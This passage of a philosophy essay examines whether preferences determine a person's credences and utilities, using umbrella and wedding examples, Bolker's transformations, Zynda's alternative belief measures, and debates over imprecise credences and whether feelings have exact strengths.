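The uniqueness depends on Savage's restriction to utility functions that give a consequence the same utility in every state. Being dry with both hands free, for example, must be worth as much to the agent in a downpour as in sunshine. His axioms require her to rank consequences the same way in every state, but they don't require the differences in utility between them to be equally large. A theorist who assumes equal differences is adding something that her preferences don't show.

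### Two people who always choose alike

Suppose Nora thinks there is a 50% chance of rain. Taking an umbrella is worth 6 to her if it rains and 4 if it stays dry. Leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 8 if it stays dry. Taking it has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has an expected utility of 4, so she takes it.

Priya thinks there is a 75% chance of rain, but she minds getting wet less than Nora does. Taking an umbrella is worth only 2 to her if it rains, and her other three values are the same as Nora's. Her expected utilities are 2.5 for taking it and 2 for leaving it, so she takes it too.

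They would agree about any other act as well. Suppose a raincoat is worth 3 to Nora in the rain and 6 in the dry, for an expected utility of 4.5. To Priya it is worth 1 in the rain and 6 in the dry, for an expected utility of 2.25. Both women prefer the umbrella to the raincoat and the raincoat to nothing. Priya's expected utilities will be exactly half of Nora's as long as every act is worth a third as much to Priya as to Nora in the rain and the same to both in the dry.

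This works for any number of states. Write *p(s)* for the agent's credence in state *s*, and *u(f,s)* for the utility of what act *f* gives her in that state. Choose any positive number *c(s)* for each state. Multiply each credence by *c(s)*, and divide by the total *Z* so that the new credences add up to 1. Then divide every utility in that state by *c(s)*. The new expected utility of the act is

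Σ [*p(s)c(s)* / *Z*] × [*u(f,s)* / *c(s)*] = (1/*Z*) × Σ *p(s)u(f,s)*.

The *c(s)* terms cancel, so the expected utility of every act is its old value divided by *Z*, and the ranking stays the same. Setting *c* to 3 for rain and 1 for dry weather turns Nora's numbers into Priya's. Nora's credences of 0.5 become 1.5 and 0.5, which add up to 2, and dividing by 2 gives 0.75 and 0.25.

*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* points out that the old and new credences may have very little in common. The new credences can be almost any probability function that doesn't assign zero to a state that previously had some probability. So if utilities can vary with the state, a person's choices don't even show which of two states she thinks more likely. For example, Nora thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely and Priya thinks rain is three times as likely as dry weather, but no choice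 among acts distinguishes them.

### What a rough report adds

Someone who had watched all of Nora's choices could simply ask her how likely she thinks rain is. If she could introspect an exact answer of 0.5, it would rule out Priya's numbers. But suppose she can say only that it is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.8. Since Nora's credences are even, the odds of rain in any new description equal the ratio of *c*(rain) to *c*(dry). Her report therefore allows every ratio from 2/3 to 4. These are some of the descriptions that fit both her choices and her report:

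| Credence in rain | *c*(rain) ÷ *c*(dry) | Value of umbrella in rain | Value of umbrella in the dry | Expected utility of taking it | Expected utility of leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2/3 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 2 | 1.6 |

(Leaving the umbrella at home is worth 0 in the rain and 8 in the dry throughout.)

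The descriptions differ a good deal. In every row, carrying an umbrella on a dry day gives her 4 instead of 8, a loss of 4. Having one in the rain gains her more than 8 in the top row and less than 2 in the bottom row. The observer can't tell whether she thinks rain is more likely than not, or whether a soaking would bother her more than carrying an umbrella all day would.

If Nora could report her credence more precisely, as between 0.45 and 0.55, the value of an umbrella in the rain would have to be between about 4.9 and 7.3, instead of between 1.5 and 9. But any range wider than a point still allows infinitely many descriptions, and if Williamson is right about margins for error, she can never know her exact credence.

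She could also report on her desires. Suppose she is sure that a soaking would be worse than carrying an umbrella for nothing. The value of having an umbrella in the rain must then be more than 4, so the ratio of *c*(rain) to *c*(dry) must be less than 1.5 and her credence in rain must be below 0.6. Together with her earlier report, this puts her credence between 0.4 and 0.6. The comparison halves the range of her possible credences without requiring her to introspect any more finely. With more states, she would need more reports, since ten kinds of weather, for example, have nine independent ratios.

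Even if we knew Nora's credence exactly, her choices would not reveal everything about her desires. Adding 10 to both of her dry-weather values raises both expected utilities by 5, so she still takes the umbrella. The new values could describe someone who longs for a dry day, while the original ones could describe someone who hardly cares about the weather as long as she is prepared for it. Her umbrella choices are the same either way because she can't choose the weather.

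### Choices that nobody faces

Some theorists have tried to solve the problem by asking about imaginary choices. Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind showed how to recover a unique probability function if one also knows what the agent would prefer given some hypothetical probabilities of the states. Wakker (1987) builds on their work in *Subjective Probabilities for State Dependent Continuous Utility*.

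This helps because two people who agree on every choice they really face can disagree about an imagined one. Suppose Nora and Priya each imagine that the toss of a fair coin will decide whether it rains. Nora would still take her umbrella, because her expected utilities are still 5 for taking it and 4 for leaving it. Priya would leave hers at home, because taking it would now be worth 3 and leaving it would be worth 4.

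If we tried to make the imaginary choice real by showing Priya a forecast that gives rain a 50% chance, her choice would reveal her utilities only if she believed the forecast. Whether she believes it is a question about her credences. If she half ignores it and her credence stays at 0.75, she will choose exactly as Nora does.

According to Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, the usual view has been that the problem can be solved only when the agent can influence which state comes about. For example, if Nora could pay to make dry weather more likely, the price she was willing to pay would be evidence of how much she wanted it. Baccelli argues that there is a solution even for agents without such influence. But in *Do Bets Reveal Beliefs?*, Baccelli argues that any complete solution requires preferences that extend beyond choices.

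If so, the observer has to rely on something like a self-report. Priya must say what she would do if a coin toss determined the weather, and she may get it wrong. She could predict her behaviour from her past rather than by introspection, but her answer still isn't a record of anything she has done.

### Beliefs and desires about the same propositions

Savage's framework allows any consequence to go with any state, so an agent has to rank odd acts, such as one that gets her soaked in dry weather and one that keeps her dry without an umbrella in a storm. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided this in *The Logic of Decision* (1965) by attaching both credence and desirability to propositions. One can think it likely that it will rain tomorrow, and also want it to rain. A proposition's desirability is the probability-weighted average of the desirabilities of the ways it could be true. Since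 "I take an umbrella" is also a proposition, Jeffrey doesn't need a separate class of acts.

The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out how far an agent's preferences determine her credences and desirabilities in this theory. If the functions *P* and *U* fit her preferences, so do

*P′(X)* = *P(X)*(*cU(X)* + *d*) and *U′(X)* = (*aU(X)* + *b*) / (*cU(X)* + *d*),

where *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are constants that satisfy three conditions. First, *ad* − *bc* must be greater than 0, which keeps the order of her preferences. Second, *cU(X)* + *d* must be greater than 0 for every proposition she ranks, since otherwise some of them would get a probability of zero or less. Finally, *cU(T)* + *d* must equal 1, where *T* is a proposition that is certainly true, so that certainty still has probability 1.

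Suppose a man is planning an outdoor wedding. He thinks rain is as likely as not, and assigns a desirability of −4 to rain and +4 to dry weather. The average is 0, which is the desirability of *T*. Suppose also that nothing he ranks is below −7 or above 7. Setting *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 1/8 and *d* = 1 satisfies all three conditions. His credence in rain becomes 0.5 × (1 − 4/8) = 0.25, and rain's desirability becomes −4 ÷ 0.5 = −8. His credence in dry weather becomes 0.75, and its desirability about 2.7. He is undecided about the weather and moderately worried by rain on the original description, but on the new one he is optimistic about the weather and thinks rain would be twice as bad.

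This freedom is smaller than what state-dependent utilities allow, because the factor that multiplies a credence depends only on how desirable the proposition is. Two equally desirable propositions therefore keep the same ratio of probabilities. If the wedding planner is as keen on the band arriving as on his cousin coming, and thinks the band is twice as likely to arrive, then every description that fits his preferences will make the band's arrival twice as probable as his cousin's.

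A single exact introspective report could also remove the freedom. If we know the man's true credence in rain, the equation for *P′* gives *c*, the condition on certainty gives *d*, and all his other credences follow. The report has to be about a proposition he would welcome or regret, because a proposition exactly as desirable as *T* has the same credence whatever the value of *c*. A rough report only narrows the range of *c*.

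If there is no limit to how good or how bad things can be for the agent, his preferences alone determine unique credences. Any value of *c* other than 0 would make *cU(X)* + *d* negative for some sufficiently good or bad proposition, so *c* has to be 0. Few people can be sure that their desires have no limit in either direction, so it would be strange if having exact credences about the weather depended on that.

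### Degrees of belief that are not probabilities

All the descriptions so far use probabilities. In *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, Zynda (2000) argued that preferences can't establish even that an agent's degrees of belief are probabilities. He proposed a different measure of belief, 9*p* + 1, where *p* is the probability. It runs from 1 for impossible propositions to 10 for certain ones, and its values don't add up as probabilities do. Nora's belief in rain and her belief in dry weather are each 5.5, for a total of 11, but her belief that it will be one or the other is 10.

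Someone who maximised expected utility with these numbers would sometimes choose differently, so Zynda also changed the decision rule. The new rule multiplies the degree of belief by the utility in each state, as usual, but then subtracts the utility once before adding up the results. For Nora's umbrella this gives (5.5 × 6 − 6) + (5.5 × 4 − 4) = 45, and for leaving it at home (5.5 × 0 − 0) + (5.5 × 8 − 8) = 36. These totals are nine times her expected utilities of 5 and 4, so she makes the same choices.

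*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* adds a multiplicative version, in which each degree of belief is 10 to the power of *p*. To value an option, one raises each degree of belief to the power of the corresponding utility and multiplies the results. Taking the umbrella then comes to 10⁵ and leaving it at home comes to 10⁴. The ranking is the same, but Nora's degrees of belief now have a curved relationship to her probabilities instead of a straight-line one.

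In another version, Nora also has an attitude to risk. Suppose her degrees of belief in rain and in dry weather are both 0.6, but she discounts uncertain prospects so that a degree of belief of 0.6 affects her decisions only as much as a probability of 0.5 would. Economists call such theories rank-dependent because they apply the discount to the better consequences of an act. Taking the umbrella guarantees her at least 4, and rain would give her 2 more, so its value is 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 5. Leaving it guarantees her 0, and dry weather would give her 8 more, so its value is 0 + 0.5 × 8 = 4. Both values are the same as they were originally.

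Zynda concludes that representation theorems alone don't show that anyone's degrees of belief are probabilities. One could give up the idea that credences are real states that explain choices, or hold that only their qualitative features are real. Otherwise one needs a further argument for preferring the probabilistic description.

### Which differences are only notation

Donald Davidson thought that several assignments of beliefs, desires and meanings could fit a person equally well, and that this was no more troubling than being able to give a temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If the descriptions of Nora and Priya differ only in this way, they describe the same state of mind.

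*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* proposes a test for when two descriptions of an agent express the same thing. The test assumes that credences and utilities are real, independent quantities that jointly cause preferences. Two descriptions are equivalent if one rule translates each credence by itself, another translates each utility by itself, and both rules are reversible and preserve every preference. The two descriptions may use different decision rules.

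Length provides a precedent. A 1-metre rod and a 2-metre rod laid end to end measure 3 metres. We could instead represent each length by 10 to the power of its number of metres, so that these three lengths become 10, 100 and 1,000, and multiply where we now add. Laws of physics that mention length would look different, but the rods would be the same.

By this test, Zynda's 9*p* + 1 is harmless because it turns every credence of 0.5 into 5.5, whatever the credence is about and however much the agent cares. The multiplicative version is harmless for the same reason, and so are changes to the unit and zero of utility. Elliott quotes Builes and colleagues as saying that there is nothing "0.69-ish" about a degree of confidence, and that 69 or 732.6 could represent it equally well in a suitable system.

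The difference between Nora and Priya fails the test. Nora's credences in rain and dry weather are both 0.5, but one of Priya's is 0.75 and the other is 0.25. No rule based only on the number 0.5 could produce both results. The wedding planner's credences fail in the same way, because their new values depend on what he wants. In both cases the old and new credences are also on the same scale, from 0 for impossible to 1 for certain. Nora's 0.5 and Priya's 0.75 are therefore different strengths of belief, like the temperatures 20°C and 30°C, rather than the same strength in different units, like 20°C and 68°F.

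The rank-dependent description is a less clear case. On the usual reading, it describes a different psychology, since Nora has an attitude to risk that she lacked before. But one could also read her 0.6 and her discount as two parts of a mechanism that together amount to a credence of 0.5. Under the test, the description is then a more detailed account of the same credence.

Zynda discusses a stricter approach, which treats as real only what all the fitting descriptions share. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* objects that the same reasoning would wrongly make it meaningless to add metres, because the ordinary and multiplicative measures of length don't have addition in common. Zynda argued that his approach would preserve at least the order of a person's degrees of belief. If state-dependent descriptions also had to share the features that count as real, even the order would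 be lost, because rain is more likely than dry weather for Priya but not for Nora.

A philosopher who thinks that preferences are all there is can reject the test. Konek's *Comparative Probabilities* describes de Finetti and Savage as treating comparisons of confidence as a kind of preference. According to a thesis that Jeffrey named the primacy of practical reason, belief states that go with identical preferences are "in fact one and the same". Nora and Priya would then have the same beliefs. That is hard to accept if they would disagree about what to do when a coin decides the weather, and harder still if they sincerely give different answers when a friend asks how likely rain is.

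### Separating goals from irrationality

Nora and Priya both choose the act with the highest expected utility, but if people can also be irrational, many more descriptions fit their choices. *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), by the AI researchers Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, concerns machines that try to learn what people want by observing them. It divides an agent into a reward function, which represents her goals, and a planner, which turns those goals into behaviour, perhaps badly. An observer sees only the behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with it, given a suitable planner.

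For example, Nora may want to stay dry and be good at getting what she wants. Or she may want to get soaked, but be so irrational that she always chooses the act that is worst by her own standards. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, because reversing the sign of all her utilities and also making her choose the lowest expected utility cancel out. She may even have no goals and just follow a rule of picking up an umbrella whenever the sky is grey.

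Simplicity does not rule out the odder descriptions. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and found that some absurd pairs of goals and planners are almost as simple as any pair could be. Examples include an agent who wants to behave exactly as she does and is perfectly rational, and one who wants not to behave as she does and is perfectly irrational. A realistic account of a person, with ordinary desires and a list of human biases, is likely to be more complicated than either. To choose the realistic account, an observer needs assumptions beyond the behaviour itself about what people want or how they go wrong.

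These differences are substantive, since someone who wanted to help Nora would lend her an umbrella on one description and hide it on another. But Nora needs hardly any precision to tell the descriptions apart. She only has to know that she would rather not get soaked, and Bayne and Spener think it perverse to doubt coarse judgements of that kind. Her saying so doesn't completely solve the observer's problem, because speaking is also behaviour, and a person who always defeated her own purposes would say the opposite of what she meant to. But doubting her to that extent is much more far-fetched than doubting the accuracy of introspection.

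### Simplicity and charity

Savage's description of Nora is simpler than a state-dependent one, since it needs only one utility for each consequence. Zynda lists simplicity among the things that might single out the probabilistic description. Simplicity is a good reason to choose between descriptions that differ only in notation, which is why nobody uses 9*p* + 1. But if the descriptions differ in substance, the simpler one may be false. For example, a theorist who insisted on constant utilities would misdescribe the man whose wife is having an operation, because how much he cares about money depends on how the operation goes.

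Davidson and David Lewis relied on versions of a principle of charity, under which an interpreter should prefer descriptions that make people reasonable. Charity works better than simplicity against the absurd cases in Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because a person who wants to get soaked and always fails is not reasonable. It also helps with Nora, because if she has just read a forecast of a 50% chance of rain, a charitable interpreter will attribute to her a credence of 0.5 and not 0.75.

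But the interpreter would also attribute 0.5 to Priya, since she makes the same choices and may have read the same forecast. He would be wrong, and would never find out from her choices that she is a pessimist. Charity also gives less guidance when the evidence is vague. If the only evidence is a few clouds, credences of 0.4 and 0.6 may both be reasonable, which leaves him with a range much like the one he got from Nora's own report.

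### Credence without preference

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek deny that we need to define credence by preferences. In *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), they describe a Zen monk who has credences about many things but is indifferent between all outcomes. No bet would reveal what he believes, because he doesn't care whether he wins. Konek gives a similar example of two people in a state of nirvana who have the same preferences but disagree about which things are more probable than others. Eriksson and Hájek suggest treating credence as a primitive concept, which we understand through its use in our theories of belief rather than through a definition.

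If credence is primitive, Nora and Priya can differ in their credences even if none of their choices will show it, so there can be a fact about which of the two descriptions is correct. But an observer still can't tell from Nora's choices whether her credence is 0.5 or 0.75, and Nora can tell only as well as introspection allows.

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that a representation theorem couldn't define credence even if it assigned each agent unique credences. The theorem shows that someone whose preferences obey the axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility, but this doesn't mean they actually do so, just as a cash machine can be represented as a human bank teller without being one. They imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him Moriarty's credences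 and utilities but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes now wants to put Irene Adler in danger, and knows how to, but still prefers the course that keeps her safe. Because his preferences are the same, the theorem would still assign him his old credences, even though he no longer has them.

Meacham and Weisberg argue that ruling out such a state of mind requires a further assumption about how beliefs, desires and preferences are connected. If the assumption is empirical, they think the evidence is against it. People who know that cockroaches are harmless will leave the room to avoid brushing one off a desk, and people often give in to temptations they know are bad for them. If the assumption isn't empirical, they think the resulting view is uninteresting. Defining "credence" as whatever function the theorem yields wouldn't show what Holmes believes.

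Some readers will find the Holmes example too strange to be coherent, but the argument doesn't depend on it alone. Meacham and Weisberg also point out that beliefs are connected to fear, anger, perception and memory as well as to preference, and they see no reason why only one of these connections should determine how strong a belief is. They favour treating credence and utility as theoretical notions that psychologists have yet to make precise. Evidence for a description of someone's credences and utilities can then come from any part of their mental life. For example, if Nora and Priya both forget their umbrellas and it rains, Nora should be more surprised than Priya and should mind more.

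## Whether mental states have exact strengths

If you look for a number for your confidence about your neighbour's sardines and don't find one, you may conclude that there isn't one. The strength of that inference depends on how likely you were to find the number if it existed. Looking round a living room and seeing no elephant is excellent evidence that there isn't one, but seeing no flea is hardly any evidence that there are none, because you would probably see none even if there were some.

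So the inference needs an extra premise, that people can usually detect the exact strengths of their mental states when these exist. If Williamson is right, nobody can, and on Morales's account introspection is too noisy to detect them. A person who estimates her own confidence with an error of three points won't find an exact number, whether or not there is one. Carr (2019) points out in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences* that she would have the same trouble with an imprecise credence. If hers ran from 0.3 to 0.4, she wouldn't know that either.

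Mahtani's other reason for doubt, which doesn't depend on introspection, is that nothing about you seems to make your credence 0.352 rather than 0.353. If a credence is just the rate at which you would bet, and you would name slightly different rates on a whim, then no single rate is your credence. But this argument also assumes that credence is a betting rate. If it is instead a quantity in the brain, and your bets depend on both that quantity and your whims, one exact credence could lead you to say 0.352 on Monday and 0.353 on Tuesday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is controversial whether the brain contains anything stable enough to be that quantity.

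Carr thinks it is reasonable to expect such states to be precise, at least to a high resolution. She compares them with blood pressure, which has a fairly exact value even though bodies are finite and messy. But she grants that, in creatures like us, there may be no psychological difference between a credence of 0.8 and one of 0.8000000000000001. So a credence could be exact to two or three decimal places but not to sixteen.

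### Sets of credences

The philosopher James Joyce, like Levi, represents a person's beliefs with a set of probability functions. On his view, you are more confident of one thing than of another only if every function in the set gives the first a higher probability.

Suppose for simplicity that your set has three probability functions. They give probabilities of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40 to your neighbour having at least one tin of sardines, and 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 to her having more than ten. You are then more confident that she has at least one tin than that she has more than ten, because all three functions make it more probable. But suppose they give rain tomorrow probabilities of 0.38, 0.33 and 0.36. Rain is more probable than at least one tin on the first function and less probable on the second, so you are not more confident of one than of the other. You aren't equally confident of them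 either. If you were, a little extra evidence for rain would make you more confident of rain, but adding 0.01 to each probability of rain still leaves it less probable than at least one tin on the second function.

Describing each credence only by its range would lose some information about how credences compare. If you have no idea how a coin is biased, your credence that the next toss will land heads may range from 0 to 1, and so may your credence that the next two tosses will both land heads. Every probability function representing your beliefs still makes the first outcome at least as likely as the second, so you can be sure of that comparison even though the ranges are identical.

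Joyce's case for sets rests on the difference between balanced evidence and hardly any evidence. An orthodox Bayesian may give heads a credence of 0.5 both for a coin she knows is fair and for a coin she knows nothing about. Joyce would give heads 0.5 for the fair coin and a wide range of credences for the other. His view also helps explain why many people would rather bet on the fair coin.

Evidence can fail to narrow a credence that covers a very wide range. Suppose you know that a coin lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, and your credence that it favours heads takes every value from 0 to 1. Ten heads in a row multiply the odds that it favours heads by 1,024. That raises a starting value of 0.001 to about 0.5, but it raises one in a million only to about 0.001, and the range includes still lower values. Your credence therefore still runs from 0 to 1, and would even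 after a thousand heads. Ten heads would persuade most people, so they can't have started with a range like that. Susanna Rinard, whose work the encyclopedia entry discusses, argues that such a range is never a legitimate state of belief.

### No credence, or a vague one

A more radical response is that you have no credence about the sardines at all. *Vagueness and Imprecise Credence* considers this conclusion, which seems to follow if your credence is the betting rate you would name and there is no single rate you would name.

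Mahtani replies that the same argument would show that you have no height. Your height is the distance from your soles to the top of your head when you stand up straight, but you can stand up straight in many ways, some with the neck stretched a little further. The argument would also show that you have no resting heart rate, which would make it hard to explain why a doctor asks for it and uses your answer in her diagnosis. Mahtani concludes that you do have a height, a resting heart rate and a credence about the sardines, but that it is vague what they are.

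Mahtani explains this vagueness with a standard theory called supervaluationism. On this theory, there are many acceptable ways to make a word like "bald" precise. One might count people with up to 5,739 hairs as bald, and another might stop at 5,738. A sentence is "super-true" if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. It is super-true that someone with no hair is bald, but neither super-true nor super-false that someone with 5,739 hairs is.

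Mahtani says the same of "credence". Your credence about the sardines is 0.352 on one way of making the word precise, and 0.353 on another. You have exactly one credence on each of these ways, so it is super-true that you have an exact credence, even though no single number is your credence on all of them. The orthodox Bayesian theory is therefore true on Mahtani's account. It is also super-true that you are either more confident of sardines than of rain, less confident, or equally confident, although none of the three need be super-true by itself. On Joyce's account, all three may be false.

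Mahtani's account makes it easier to compare two people's credences. Suppose your credence about the sardines runs from 0.3 to 0.5 and your flatmate's runs from 0.2 to 0.6. Your lowest value is higher than hers but your highest is lower, so a theorist who uses sets has to add a rule to decide whether you are more confident than she is. On Mahtani's account, each precise meaning of "credence" gives each of you a single number, and the claim that you are more confident is true on some of these meanings and false on others. Mahtani treats changes in one person's credence over time the same way.

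Mahtani also claims that her account handles boundaries better than a model that represents a credence as a set. If it is odd for your credence to be exactly 0.352, it is just as odd for it to run from exactly 0.3 to exactly 0.4, because nothing about you seems to make the upper limit 0.4 rather than 0.4001. A theorist could replace the set with a set of sets, but that also has exact boundaries, and each new model implies that the previous one was wrong. Mahtani can say that it is vague which ways of making "credence" precise are acceptable without giving up her original account, because a theory stated in vague words can be true.

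The encyclopedia entry defends sets on practical grounds. Someone calculating a cannonball's path can ignore the moon, while someone predicting the tides has to include it but can still ignore Venus. Likewise, a set may be detailed enough to model belief under severe uncertainty. As the entry acknowledges, this defence is weaker if the aim is a complete account of what beliefs are. Mahtani has a better answer to the question of what beliefs are.

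Her answer still allows for some exact facts. For each way of resting, a runner's heart would beat at an exact rate, and the only vagueness is in which of these rates counts as the runner's resting rate. If credence works the same way, there may be exact facts about how you would bet in each possible situation, but no fact about which of them fixes your credence.

### Two bets and a sure five dollars

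Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that perfectly rational people always have exact credences. Suppose someone offers you two bets on a claim H, one straight after the other. With bet A you lose $10 if H is true and win $15 if it is false. With bet B you win $15 if H is true and lose $10 if it is false. You know in advance that you will get both offers, you care only about money, and your opinion of H doesn't change between the offers. Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so Elga thinks no rational person would refuse both.

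Someone with an exact credence never refuses both bets. If her credence in H is *p*, bet A is worth 15(1 − *p*) − 10*p* to her, which is positive when *p* is below 0.6. Bet B is worth 15*p* − 10(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above 0.4. Every *p* from 0 to 1 meets at least one of these conditions.

But suppose your credence runs from 0.1 to 0.8. The expected value of bet A then ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of bet B from −$7.50 to $10. It seems natural that you may take or refuse each bet, in which case you may refuse both. Elga finds this absurd, but Levi accepts it because he sees no reason why a person must use the same probability function for both choices.

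One could avoid this problem by requiring people to bet as if their credence were the midpoint of their range, here 0.45. But a ticket that paid $100 if H were true would then be worth exactly $45 to them. Elga objects that evidence too thin to support an exact credence is also too thin to support an exact price.

Elga originally thought that no good rule for imprecise credences could avoid the problem, but he concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) that one does. The rule is to choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. If you follow it and plan ahead, you take both bets, because you can foresee what each choice about bet A would lead to. After taking A, you would also take bet B, because the two together guarantee you $5. After refusing A, you would refuse B, since its lowest expected value is −$7.50, and end up with nothing.

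This rule sometimes makes people pay to avoid information. Suppose a friend takes a fair coin and a statement you know nothing about. She writes the correct answer, "true" or "false", on the heads side and the other answer on the tails side, then paints the coin so that you can't tell which side is heads. She tosses it and offers you a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Before you look, your credence in heads is 0.5 and the bet is worth $2.50. If you look and see "true", the coin landed heads only if the statement is true, so your credence in heads now runs from 0 to 1. The same happens if you see "false". Either way, the bet's lowest value is −$10 and you would refuse it. Knowing this, you would pay up to $2.50 not to look.

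Others reject Elga's standard instead. Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that he assumes too much about rationality and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of choices. Chandler also denies, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, that Elga has established his conclusion. Roberts (2013) argues in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence* that we can avoid this conclusion by treating imprecise credence as a case of vagueness.

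Mahtani's account suggests how the escape might work. Every way of making "credence" precise gives you one exact credence in H, and anyone with an exact credence should take at least one of the bets. So it is super-true that you should take at least one, even if it isn't super-true of either bet that you should take it. But this simple version can't explain the choices in Ellsberg's urn puzzle, because no exact credence fits both choices. Mahtani suggests that a supervaluationist could explain them with a version of the highest-minimum rule, but that would bring back the problem about information.

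Elga's argument concerns perfectly rational people. Even if he is right that refusing both bets is a mistake, someone might make that mistake because her credence has no exact value. Elga notes that his argument does not count against theories of how less than ideal people act on imprecise credences.

### Accuracy

*The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* (Schoenfield 2017) starts from the idea that rational credences are those a person would have if she cared only about accuracy. A credence is more accurate the closer it is to the truth, so a credence of 0.9 in something true is more accurate than one of 0.6. Joyce shares this starting point.

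Suppose all you know about a coin is that its chance of landing heads is between 0.05 and 0.95. On Joyce's view, your credence in heads should cover that whole range, and so should your credence in tails. Whichever way the coin lands, you have the same range of credences in the true outcome as in the false one, so your accuracy is the same. Someone whose credence in each outcome is 0.5 is also equally accurate either way. One common measure of accuracy is 1 minus the square of the credence's distance from the truth, which gives her 0.75 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

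If your range scored 0.8 on the measure, it would always be more accurate than a credence of 0.5, which scores 0.75. Nobody who cared about accuracy would then have a credence of 0.5, even about a coin she knew to be fair. If your range scored 0.7, it would always be less accurate than 0.5, and nobody should have it. Joyce can't accept either result, because he thinks 0.5 is right for the fair coin and the range is right for the mysterious one. So if accuracy scores are numbers, the range must also score exactly 0.75, and then accuracy gives you no reason to prefer the range to 0.5.

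Schoenfield shows that a similar argument works if the accuracy of a range isn't a number. She adds that if a range is always as accurate as a credence of 0.5, there is a problem even for people who think ranges are permitted but not required. Accuracy then can't require a credence of 0.5 about the fair coin either, and nearly everyone thinks it should.

Someone who thinks that rational credences should reflect the evidence for its own sake, and not only for the sake of accuracy, can accept all this and still prefer the range. Like Elga's argument about bets, this argument doesn't show what people's credences are actually like. Schoenfield also doubts that sets of functions describe a real psychological state, because there is no agreed account of how someone in that state would behave differently from someone with an exact credence. But she doesn't conclude that everyone has exact credences.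 She finds it implausible that a number like 0.63451 represented anyone's attitude to a presidential election, and suggests that it may be indeterminate what attitude a person has.

### Uncertainty about what to believe

Carr argues that exact credences can do everything that ranges of credences are supposed to do. In an example she borrows from Elga, a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. No exact number seems right for how confident you should be that the next object will be toothpaste. Joyce would say you should have a range of credences, perhaps from 0.2 to 0.8.

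As with the sardines, it is hard to say why the range should stop at exactly 0.8. Carr considers softening its edges by giving more weight to functions that fit the evidence better. But a reasonable person already has opinions about how well various credences fit the evidence, so Carr thinks the weights are just that person's credences about which credence is rational. The person can have an exact credence of, say, 0.45 in toothpaste and be very unsure whether 0.45 is the credence she ought to have.

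Exact credences can also reflect how much evidence someone has. Suppose you think every possible bias of a mysterious coin is equally likely. Your credence in heads is 0.5, but after three heads in a row it rises to 0.8. If you had known the coin was fair, your credence would have stayed at 0.5. According to the encyclopedia entry, however, this difference doesn't explain why people prefer to bet on the fair coin before anyone has tossed either coin, since both bets have the same expected value. Carr could say the preference is irrational.

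Carr presents her view as an account of what rationality requires, and allows that sets may describe real people better. Interpretivists have more trouble separating these two questions, because they think a person's credences are whatever best explains and rationalises her behaviour. If rational people must behave as if they had exact credences, an interpretivist has no reason to attribute ranges to them. But Carr also mentions an opposing argument by Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson. Many combinations of credences and utilities fit a finite person's dispositions equally well, as they fitted Nora's choices. If her credences are nothing more than those dispositions, no single combination is the correct one.

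### What would give a pleasure an exact strength

Levi's and Joyce's main reason for imprecise credences is that a belief can be too precise for the evidence. This doesn't apply to feelings, because nobody needs evidence to be in pain. Elga's argument that rationality requires exact credences doesn't apply to feelings either. But Mahtani's question about credence does, since we can still ask what would make the strength of a feeling one number and not another.

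Carr thinks there is a precise degree to which she feels pain or hunger. She says her pain might be spread from 0.2 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, but not across the whole scale. However, it is less obvious what makes pain a quantity than what makes blood pressure one, since blood pressure is force per unit area.

The numbers may come from relations among feelings. Suppose a swim is more pleasant than a slice of cake, which is more pleasant than a cup of tea. If these pleasures have only an order, the scale is ordinal, and a pleasure's strength is just its place in that order. But suppose the steps from no pleasure to tea, from tea to cake, and from cake to swimming are also equal. Then if no pleasure counts as 0 and tea as 1, cake must be 2 and swimming 3.

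If the pleasure of eating cake has strength 2 and the pleasure of a swim has strength 3, a walk that is better than the cake but not as good as the swim has a strength between 2 and 3. Smaller steps let us place it more exactly, for example at 2.5 if it is halfway between them. If pleasures come only in steps of a tenth, their strengths are still exact, as prices in whole pence are, but no pleasure has a strength of 2.53. If there is no fact about whether the walk is closer to the cake or to the swim, its strength has no exact value, however well the person knows her own feelings.

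Each of these relations is open to doubt, starting with order. Someone may be unable to say whether she enjoyed a hot bath more than a funny film. If she enjoyed them equally, she should enjoy a slightly better bath more than the film, but she may still be unable to say. Philosophers often take this as a sign that two things can't be ranked, but here it is weak evidence, because noisy introspection would have the same effect. If her enjoyment is 60 for the bath and 61 for the film, and she can't detect differences of less than 3, raising the bath to 62 won't let her tell which she enjoyed more.

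The example also shows that anyone who believes feelings have exact strengths has to accept that two feelings can differ in strength without seeming to. Pleasures of 60 and 62 seem equal to the person, and so do pleasures of 62 and 64, but 64 seems stronger than 60. If each pleasure were only as strong as it seemed, 60 would equal 62 and 62 would equal 64, yet 64 would be stronger than 60, which is impossible.

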